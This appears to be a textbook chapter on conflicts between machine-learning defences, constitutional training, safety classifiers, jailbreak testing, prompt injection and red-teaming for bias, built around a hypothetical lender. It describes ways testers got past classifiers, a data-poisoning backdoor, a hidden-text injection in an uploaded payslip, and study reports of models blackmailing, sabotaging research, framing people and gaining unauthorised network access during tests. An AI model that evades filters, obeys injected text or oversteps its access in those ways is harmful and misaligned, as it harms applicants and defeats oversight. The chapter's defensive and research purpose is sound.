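Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed research on how a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Memorisation is measured for a single record, as the chance that the model labels the record correctly after training on it minus the chance that it would do so without training on it. If those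 chances are 95% and 30%, the model has largely memorised the record.

More training data reduces overfitting, because a new case is more likely to resemble one the model trained on. Models tend to memorise rare records, since few others contain the same information, and a model with more parameters can memorise more. Memorised records also tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the model's answer.

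To predict a side effect, a developer looks for a factor related to both the defence and the risk. Using the defence should raise the risk if both increase or both decrease with that factor, and lower it if one increases while the other decreases.

### Two conflicts and a partial alliance

Adversarial training makes membership inference easier. It fits the model's decision boundary around individual training records so that the model resists altered versions of them, and this makes the model memorise more about each record. The model's behaviour on those records then differs more from its behaviour on new ones, and membership inference relies on that difference. A lender that hardens its model against edited applications could therefore make it easier to find out who had once applied for a loan.

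The factors are better at explaining why adversarial training raises the risk of membership inference than at predicting that it will. In Duddu and colleagues' tables, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them, including distance to the decision boundary, indicate a lower risk. The prediction is correct only if an expert decides that the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on new ones matters most.

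The usual defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a model reveals. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the training data. Studying the model can raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1, or 99.97% if ε is 8. The limit applies to each record separately, so for someone who applied for three loans, ε is effectively three times as large.

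Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each step, the training software calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and mixes in random noise.

Private training can make a model less accurate for minority groups. Suppose 900 majority records each have a pull of length 1, and 100 minority records, which the model still gets wrong, each have a pull of length 4. If the pulls within each group point the same way, the minority contributes 400 of the total 1,300, or 31%. If the software cuts every pull to a length of 1, the minority's share falls to 10%, and the noise then obscures more of what remains. Duddu and colleagues cite studies in which private training widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and a smaller ε widened it further. The formal privacy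 guarantee is the same for everyone, but Duddu and colleagues also report weaker protection in practice for rare classes. The same people could therefore get less accurate results and gain less privacy.

Differential privacy can also help against poisoning, because it limits the influence of unusual data such as a few poisoned records. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this in *AMULET* on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of short texts. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training records so that a trigger word would make the model give the answer the attacker chose.

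| Poisoned records | Attack success with ordinary training | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training reduced accuracy by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. With thousands of poisoned records, the model learned the attack as it would a genuine pattern, so private training lowered accuracy without protecting against the attack.

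Waheed and colleagues connect these results to the mathematical guarantee, which weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. For a group of k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). For 67 records at ε = 1, that is about 10^29, so the guarantee is very weak. The protection at 67 records was found by experiment against one attack, and a different attack might get past it.

The benefit is also mostly one-way. Duddu and colleagues report that when a developer removes unusual records and retrains, the new model memorises other records, which exposes different people to membership inference.

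Equal approval rates and the privacy of applicants' group membership come closer to reinforcing each other. In the lender's ordinary month, 500 of the 920 approved applicants belong to the first group, so anyone who learns of an approval can guess that group and be right 54% of the time. If the approval rates were equal, the decision would reveal nothing about the applicant's group.

### Testing two predictions

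Duddu and colleagues used their method to predict two interactions they had not found in earlier research. They picked these because they already had convenient code for them.

Researchers predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output. Using census records with ten attributes, they trained an income model against a second network that tried to guess each person's race and sex from the model's answers. This raised the disparate impact ratio for sex from 0.30 to 0.91 and lowered accuracy from 84% to 78%. An attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, however, the fair model was no harder to attack than the ordinary one. The attacker's error against the ordinary model was already 0.93 with 20 attributes, so most of the privacy gain was available without fairness training.

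The other prediction was that explanations would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. The attacker saw only explanations and had to tell whether women made up 50% of the training records or some other share. When the alternative was 10%, the attacker was right 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the explanation method, compared with 50% for guessing. Against the smallest of four models, the attacker did little better than chance. All four were about equally accurate, so a developer could have removed most of this leak by choosing the smallest, with little effect on accuracy.

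They also expected adding attributes to reduce the leak, but the evidence is mixed. For one explanation method, the attacker's accuracy fell from 81% with 15 attributes to 50% with 35, but was 70% when the model used all 42.

Both main predictions held, which is encouraging, but two convenient cases on one census dataset are a limited test of a method meant to cover dozens of interactions.

### How often combinations fail

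A developer also needs to know whether two defences will still work when combined. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) offer Def\Con, a short series of questions for predicting this without training a model. It predicts a conflict if a later defence overwrites an earlier one's changes or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, some owners put a harmless backdoor in their model as a watermark to recognise stolen copies, and a defence that removes backdoors will remove the watermark too.

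They then tested 30 pairs on pictures of clothes and faces, and counted a conflict if either defence did worse than it had alone on any dataset. Eight pairs conflicted, and adjusting the settings resolved one of the conflicts. Def\Con predicted 27 of the 30 results correctly, and its three errors were all missed conflicts.

In one of the missed conflicts, adversarial training gave the face model a robust accuracy of 37%, but pruning, which removes parts of a model that respond to backdoors, then reduced this to zero. Measuring ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it rose from 73% to 80% after pruning.

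In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs such experiments automatically and used it on more than 700 combinations. They compared 15 pairs with earlier research. In eight of these, the two defences conflicted with each other, including both pairings of differential privacy with a defence against altered inputs. Three of the 15 results contradicted earlier findings or predictions. The order of defences sometimes mattered. When a later defence was also present, removing unusual records worked better before adding a watermark than after.

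Sharma and colleagues used one type of image model, one dataset and an ε of 50, which gives almost no formal privacy. They report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in over 95% of combinations, but they count improvements as interference, so this figure is not a failure rate.

Amulet, a software library by Waheed and colleagues, measures how a single defence changes other risks, so it doesn't give a failure rate for combined defences. How to interpret its results also depends on the baseline. As Waheed and colleagues strengthened adversarial training on a census model, copies of the model went from matching its answers 95% of the time to 98%, and they suggest that the defence may make models easier to steal. But in a separate test, copies of an undefended census model matched its answers 99% of the time.

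Neither seven failures in 30 nor eight in 15 is a good estimate for the lender. The Def\Con experiments left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including every pairing of adversarial training, differential privacy and fairness training. Landseer's published results include no pair with a fairness method. The pairs that matter most for ethics principles therefore have the least systematic evidence, although individual studies such as Rivas and Frank's fill part of the gap.

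### Which conflicts are unavoidable

If tuning fails to resolve a conflict, better settings or a better method may still exist. Only a proof can show that a conflict is permanent, and few such proofs exist.

Duddu and colleagues cite proofs that a useful yes-or-no classifier cannot be both differentially private and fair. Cummings and colleagues prove this for exactly equal error rates, but they also show that privacy is compatible with approximate fairness. A lender that requires a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 rather than perfect equality therefore cannot cite their proof as a reason to give up privacy or fairness.

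By definition, differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from a small group. With an ε of 0.1, adding or removing five people's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65, so the model can learn little that is found only in those records. For a group of 500, the same formula gives a factor of e^50, which is too large to constrain the model in practice. If a private model is inaccurate for a group that large, the more likely cause is the way training clips each record's gradient and adds noise. Researchers have already reduced that harm by varying how much they clip different gradients.

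The link between adversarial training and membership inference also looks more like a flaw in current practice than an unavoidable conflict. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that larger training sets weaken the link. The conflict is inherent in watermarks that rely on backdoors, but an owner could identify stolen copies another way.

### Choosing and recording a trade-off

A developer can deal with these conflicts in four steps:

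1. List every protection, the property it serves and the stage at which it acts.
2. Predict conflicts from shared factors and from Def\Con's questions, and look for a way round each one, such as a smaller model or more data from a small group.
3. Train the final model with every protection in place. Measure every property on that model, by group and under attack, and compare it with an undefended model and with models that have one protection each.
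4. Record which losses remain, who accepted them and why.

The prediction step saves time, but it cannot replace the measurements, given how often the published results disagree.

Sanderson and colleagues warn against letting one principle take priority by default, which can easily happen without anyone intending it. If a contract requires an ε of 1 and nobody has to report accuracy for small groups, privacy will take priority over that accuracy whenever the two conflict, and the harm to people in those groups may never be reported.

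Suppose the lender has measured four versions of its model. The figures are invented. An attacker would succeed at membership inference 50% of the time by guessing.

| Version | Accuracy | Disparate impact ratio under attack | Membership inference success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 84% | 0.84 | 62% |
| Weak differential privacy | 82% | 0.81 | 54% |
| Weak differential privacy, larger model | 81% | 0.80 | 57% |
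| Strong differential privacy | 78% | 0.76 | 51% |

The lender can discard the larger model because the version above it is better on every measure. Choosing among the other three requires a value judgment. One method is to combine the measures into a weighted score. This makes the priorities explicit, but it lets a gain in accuracy offset a failure of privacy. A score that heavily favoured accuracy would select the version with no differential privacy. Another method is to set a minimum standard for each property and then pick the most accurate version that meets them all. If the lender requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and an attack success rate of at most 55%, only the version with weak differential privacy qualifies.

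Minimum standards suit the lender better, since it has already promised applicants a ratio of 0.8. But the standards largely determine which version of the model is chosen, so the safeguards for choosing a fairness metric apply here too. Applicants should have a say in the standards, and the lender should commit to them before seeing the results. If no version meets them, the lender has to relax a standard openly, find a better method or not use the model.

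The record for this choice might state that the head of lending accepted a two-point loss of accuracy and a fall in the ratio from 0.84 to 0.81 to cut membership inference success from 62% to 54%. It should also give the accuracy for each group, any objections and the reason for rejecting strong differential privacy. The lender should repeat the measurements whenever it retrains the model or changes a protection, because the head of lending agreed only to the losses measured for this version.

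## Writing principles into a language model and its filters

The lender can set minimum standards for its scoring model because every decision is either an approval or a refusal, but a language model's output is not that simple. If the lender adds a chatbot, applicants can ask it anything, and most of their questions will be ones that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The developer therefore needs the written principle to shape the model's behaviour in cases the text doesn't mention, including those an attacker has invented to get round it.

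Developers have three main ways to write principles into a language model and its filters. They can train the model on a constitution, which is a written statement of rules or values. They can train it to reason about a written policy before it answers. They can also use a constitution to generate training data for a safety classifier, which is a separate model or internal detector that blocks prompts and answers that break a rule. Many developers combine these methods.

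### Training on a constitution

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. It is the company's final authority on these, and all other guidance and training are supposed to agree with it. OpenAI publishes a similar document, which it calls a model specification. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put the length of Claude's constitution at 20,000 words. They discuss its use in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded for better ones.

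The finished model doesn't look anything up in the document, so developers have to turn the text into training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this. They split the constitution into short sections and have a model write scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The model drafts an answer, then rewrites it with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. The developers train on the rewritten version, along with articles about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well.

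Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of its constitution, and that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit the document. A constitution is therefore evidence of what a developer intends, but not of how the model behaves.

The choice between values and fixed rules also matters more when someone is attacking. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) argues that no document can anticipate everything that comes up in millions of conversations, so the company aims for good judgment that Claude can apply in context. This suits honest users, whose circumstances differ, but an attacker can make up the context. If a model discusses dangerous chemistry with people who have a good reason, everyone else has an incentive to invent one. A flat prohibition removes that incentive because no reason will change the answer. It also turns away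 honest toxicologists, so it is easiest to defend where a single successful lie could kill many people.

### Training a model to reason over a policy

OpenAI's method, Deliberative Alignment, trains a model to work through a written safety policy before answering. The developers show a model the policy along with a prompt and have it write out its reasoning, including which parts of the policy apply. Another model grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning without the policy in the prompt. Finally, they train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can see the policy scores the answers.

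This method improves on imitating answers because the model practises applying rules to cases. A model that has only seen refusals may learn to refuse anything that mentions poison, while one that has practised applying the policy is more likely to distinguish a worried parent from a poisoner. The method doesn't protect against false premises, though. If the model accepts an attacker's false claim that the conversation is part of an authorised safety exercise, it can apply the policy correctly and still give a harmful answer.

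Written reasoning also lets developers check whether the model considered the policy, but this check may be becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than a predecessor's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a correct statement of the policy in the written reasoning is poor evidence that the policy determined the answer.

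### From a rule to a blocked answer

The best-documented example of a safety classifier built from a constitution is the system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Its constitution covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A rule becomes a blocked answer in five steps:

1. The developers write down what the filter should block and similar material it should allow. For example, they might block advice on turning a chemical into a weapon but allow advice on storing cleaning products safely. Without the second half, the classifier could learn to block chemistry in general.
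2. A language model writes a large number of synthetic prompts and answers for each category, in varied styles and with some disguised as attacks. Each example gets its label from the rule that produced it.
3. The developers train a classifier on these examples to score how likely an exchange is to break a rule.
4. They choose a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran the classifiers for their main comparisons on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that each would refuse 0.1% of them, or 1,000 in a million.
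5. When someone uses the chatbot, the classifier scores the prompt and then the answer as the model produces it. If the score crosses the threshold, the software stops the answer.

The constitution directly affects only the first two steps. The 0.1% depends on how many false alarms the developers will tolerate, so the same rules could produce a strict or a lax filter. Anyone judging such a system needs to know the threshold as well as the constitution.

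Anthropic's earlier version, published in 2025, screened prompts and answers separately. Testers found that they could get a harmful request past the prompt filter by scattering it through harmless text. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it passed the answer filter, which processed answers without the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which scores each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

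This classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so they added a cheap first stage that decides which exchanges need a closer look. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple detector that uses the numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. At each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of the model's internal activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the software averages the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole answer. It also gives most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise the probe would lose marks for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

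A probe of this kind needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token by the paper's calculation, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. In use, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. But the larger classifier only checks exchanges that the probe sends to it, so an attacker who can keep the probe's score low doesn't have to evade anything else.

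### The cost to ordinary users

The 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, and it refused 0.05%.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the new design. The earlier system, when rebuilt for the new tests, refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the new features. Two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one. The saving in computing power is clearer, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one. If the rebuilt system also added 23% to running costs, the new one adds about 0.8%.

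A refusal rate also combines correct refusals with mistaken ones and averages over all users. If 1% of conversations concerned biology or chemistry and all refusals occurred in them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those conversations end in a refusal. Most of the people affected would probably be students and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A developer who took fairness seriously would publish refusal rates by subject and language, as the lender has to publish approval rates by group.

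### How much harder the filters are to beat

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find prompting strategies that get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those from an unguarded model. The last column of this table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated by assuming that findings occur independently at a constant rate.

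| System | Computing cost (rebuilt earlier system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
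| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust. The rate fell by about half, but the second interval contains the first. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct test is more informative. If both systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 findings about 25% of the time. The equivalent figure for the final system against the rebuilt one is about 15%. The new filters may well be better, and their design gives good reasons to expect that, but these counts are too small to establish it.

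The intervals understate the true uncertainty, because testers learn from their failures and share ideas, so their queries aren't independent. The test conditions also changed. The first two filters guarded different Claude models, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later results more impressive than they look.

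Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and no strategy worked on all eight questions. The paper describes this as finding no universal jailbreak, but a footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions in a domain. The one high-risk finding seems to meet that definition.

Another footnote gives a stronger reason for caution. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that answered all eight questions for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A threat model that includes a well-funded laboratory therefore needs different evidence from the final system's clean record against bounty hunters.

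Jailbreaks also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the earlier system to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore get inaccurate instructions. The gap between the two attacks suggests that further searching could find one that reduces accuracy less, so a developer shouldn't count this loss as part of the defence.

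During testing, ordinary software bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, because a classifier can't block an exchange that never reaches it.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested filters and trained refusals from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so defenders cannot rely on the loss of accuracy seen in Anthropic's two examples.

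Some systems have become harder to jailbreak. AISI tested two systems released six months apart with requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took over seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. Because these two systems were selected for comparison and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, the comparison is little evidence about the average system. In the same round of work, AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Systems whose weights anyone can download did especially badly, partly because users can switch off the filter.

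Protection is uneven because of how developers build the filters. A classifier trained on a constitution about weapons has no examples of harms such as stalking or credit discrimination, so it offers no protection against them, however well it performs on weapons. A company can therefore accurately advertise strong safeguards that cover only a small part of the harms listed in its published principles.

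AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attack better. Across the models in a public competition on attacking AI agents, capability on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (an R² of 0.097). AISI thinks that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, and that a more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it can process a code or language that its weaker filter cannot. The competition results are correlations across existing models, and they measure attacks on agents rather than requests for weapons advice. They are still a good reason not to expect greater capability alone to make the next model robust.

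Attackers continued to get past filters in 2026. AISI argues that filters are still worth building because strong defences on the most capable systems delay the point when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives others time to prepare.

### Do broad values generalise better than narrow rules?

A filter covers the harms its developers listed, and Anthropic and others hope that training a model on broad values will also cover harms that nobody listed. The most direct evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who used three tests built on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and averaged the results across the tests.

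| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

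The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because the scenarios were of the same kind and the AI avoided wrongdoing in both. The explanations seem to account for most of the difference. The last row is more striking because the AI only gives advice in those conversations and never faces temptation, yet the effect carried over to cases where it did.

Breadth alone does not explain the improvement, though. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which the model rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training and worse than with either set of narrow examples. So well-reasoned narrow examples beat broad ones of lower quality, at least on tests that resembled the narrow examples.

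The breadth of the training mattered more on an automated audit of other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the advice conversations gave the best overall result. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, almost never blackmailed anyone after training on dilemmas like the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained with the broader methods. Narrow training can therefore make test results misleading, because it improves the score while leaving the wider problem in place and harder to detect.

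In another experiment, training on a mix of articles about the constitution and stories of admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but few people would give a model with a 19% blackmail rate access to their email.

Targeted training can evidently generalise too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten specific failures, among them deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But this is generalisation from one measure of a failure to another measure of the same failure. Kutasov and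 colleagues set a harder task, in which training on one kind of dilemma had to reduce misconduct of other kinds.

Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, is less optimistic about values. He reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best results from many attempts at a few problems, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Together they suggest that explaining the reasons behind a rule makes generalisation more likely, but that developers have to check each time whether it has occurred.

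None of this measures resistance to an attacker very well. The dilemmas are traps with fixed wording, whereas a person seeking a jailbreak can keep rephrasing the request. The research-sabotage test also suggests a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had partly detached from the character its safety training had shaped. Attackers have long asked chatbots to play other characters, and values attached to one character may not carry over to another.

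This evidence favours giving the lender's chatbot both broad values, with reasons, and narrow rules backed by filters. The values will probably work better for questions nobody foresaw, such as whether an applicant should hide a debt from a spouse. The rules and filters suit the few things the chatbot must never do, such as revealing another customer's income, because the lender can define a violation, test for it and count the failures.

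### Why prompt injection also needs limits on access

Suppose the lender replaces the chatbot with an agent that opens applicants' documents, looks up their records and sends them emails. Someone uploads a payslip with a line of hidden text telling the agent to send last week's applications to an outside address. A filter for harmful content is a poor defence here because the words are harmless, and an employee might properly ask for the same thing. The instruction is an attack because it came from a document, and the agent can't reliably distinguish text in a document from a request by an employee.

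Good values offer limited protection for a similar reason. An agent that has learned to value privacy may still send the files if the hidden text is attributed to the lender's compliance officer. Training against known injections should lower the success rate, but a fraudster who can upload 200 documents needs only one to work.

The lender can do more by limiting what a deceived agent is able to do. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. The agent that reads payslips could see one applicant's file at a time, have no way to send email, and return only a few fixed fields, such as monthly income and debt payments. Ordinary software would then pass these numbers to the scoring model. A successful injection can still falsify the attacker's own income, which the lender already checks against bank records, but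 it can't expose the other 1,999 applications that month.

This also lets the lender state a worst-case requirement, that the agent can disclose at most one applicant's file, whatever text it reads. That limit doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, so the lender doesn't have to revise it whenever someone publishes a new one.

This depends on the limits working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These weren't cases of prompt injection, and the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards. In three of the incidents, the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness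 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Tighter access limits would have contained the models regardless of their values, though better values might also have stopped them from exploiting the access they had.

Limits make an agent less useful, so developers are tempted to relax them. An agent that sees one file at a time can't notice that 30 applicants have uploaded the same payslip. The lender could have a separate program check for this by comparing documents without ever following instructions in them. If an agent needs to take a risky action, such as emailing a file, it can ask an employee to approve it first. This works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them, because an employee who approves 300 a day will probably approve the attacker's as well.

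## Red-teaming a system against its stated principles

Suppose the lender has promised that its chatbot will never reveal one customer's income to another, and that it will treat applicants fairly regardless of group. To find out whether those promises hold, the lender needs people who will try hard to break them.

### From a principle to a report

A red-team exercise can follow eight steps:

1. Choose the principle and the harm. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, advise starting from what could happen to someone and working backwards to the ways of causing it. A team that starts from clever attacks may find flaws that hurt nobody.
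2. Define a failure before testing, such as a reply that contains a figure from another customer's file.
3. Recruit varied testers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowds with little time kept to harms that were easy to produce, while subject experts explored other risks in more detail.
4. Set access and time to match the attacker's. A dishonest broker could spend weeks on the lender's chatbot, so a two-hour workshop is a poor imitation. Testers also need the whole system, including its databases and filters, because real attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts.
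5. Grade the results. The graders should not be the people who wrote the attacks, and at least two should read each disputed reply.
6. Fix the cause, and not only the prompt that exposed it.
7. Retest with the old attacks and some new ones, since a fix can introduce a new weakness.
8. Report what the team tried, how often it worked, what the lender changed and which risks nobody tested.

Some testers should behave like ordinary customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's red team plays both hostile and innocent users, and they think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to provoke it. Testing ordinary use matters most for fairness, because few applicants who get worse advice than others will have done anything unusual.

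### Testing for discrimination

A single transcript can prove that the chatbot told one customer what another earns, but discrimination seldom shows in one reply. The advice a woman receives may look sensible until someone compares it with the advice a man gets. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, one picture of a female secretary could not have shown whether the generator was biased. The team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

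The lender could send the chatbot pairs of messages that are identical except for the customer's name. Suppose it sends 1,000 pairs, and the chatbot encourages both customers to apply in 700 pairs and neither in 200. In the other 100, it encourages only the customer from the first group 65 times and only the one from the second group 35 times. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the same tendency might appear as 7 against 3, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so a small team could easily miss the problem.

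Overall, the chatbot encouraged 76.5% of the first group and 73.5% of the second, a ratio of 0.96. That would pass the lender's minimum of 0.8, so a real difference can still meet the stated requirement. The lender may want a stricter threshold, since discouraged customers never apply and so don't appear in its approval rates. It should also use several names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age or class.

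Graders also disagree more about discrimination. Feffer and colleagues separate harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, from harms they think people agree on, such as leaking private information. Of 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with disputed harms and 19 only with agreed ones, which they consider a misuse of effort. They may be right for a privacy principle, but a fairness principle is largely about disputed harms, so a team that avoided them would leave most of the principle untested. The team would do better to test for these harms and report how often its graders disagreed.

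### A public exercise in nine countries

In November and December 2024, the Singaporean government agency IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran one of the best-documented public tests for bias, with 54 experts from nine Asian countries in fields such as linguistics and sociology (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025). In workshops beforehand, the experts listed the stereotypes they knew and voted on which mattered most. The Indian group added caste, and the Vietnamese group pointed to prejudice against the young.

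The experts then tested four language models, whose names the organisers hid. They had to write as ordinary users would, with no hacking, and could use up to three prompts per attempt. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three. When the experts thought a reply was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason, and trained graders accepted or rejected the flag.

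| Language of the test | Replies flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |

A later online round with 308 participants produced 3,104 flags, of which graders accepted 1,887, or 60.8%.

IMDA takes the difference between the languages as a sign, though not proof, that safeguards are weaker outside English. The table is poor evidence for this because its percentages are shares of the replies that testers had already flagged, so they measure how often graders agreed with testers rather than how often the models failed. Staff linked to IMDA graded the English replies, while a native-level speaker from each country graded the others, so stricter English graders could have produced the whole gap. The results don't support a ranking of the four models either, because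 each one received different prompts.

The exercise was much better at finding kinds of failure. About 86% of the accepted flags needed only one prompt. The scoring encouraged single-prompt flags, but simple, ordinary requests can still bring out stereotypes. Flattering questions, such as which province has the prettiest people, worked well for this.

Other examples are harder to judge. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave them a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name respectively, and the tester flagged this as a racial stereotype. But a model that assigned those three names at random would produce the same match one time in six. Repeating the prompt 30 times would have shown whether the model favoured that match. IMDA makes a similar point about prompts that force a choice between two groups.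 The model may pick whichever group comes first, so IMDA suggests reversing the order.

The graders struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged the reply for ignoring other regions, but IMDA thought the flag might be unwarranted because many people look for a partner from a similar background.

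### What a clean result proves

Suppose the lender's testers make 300 attempts to extract another customer's income and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

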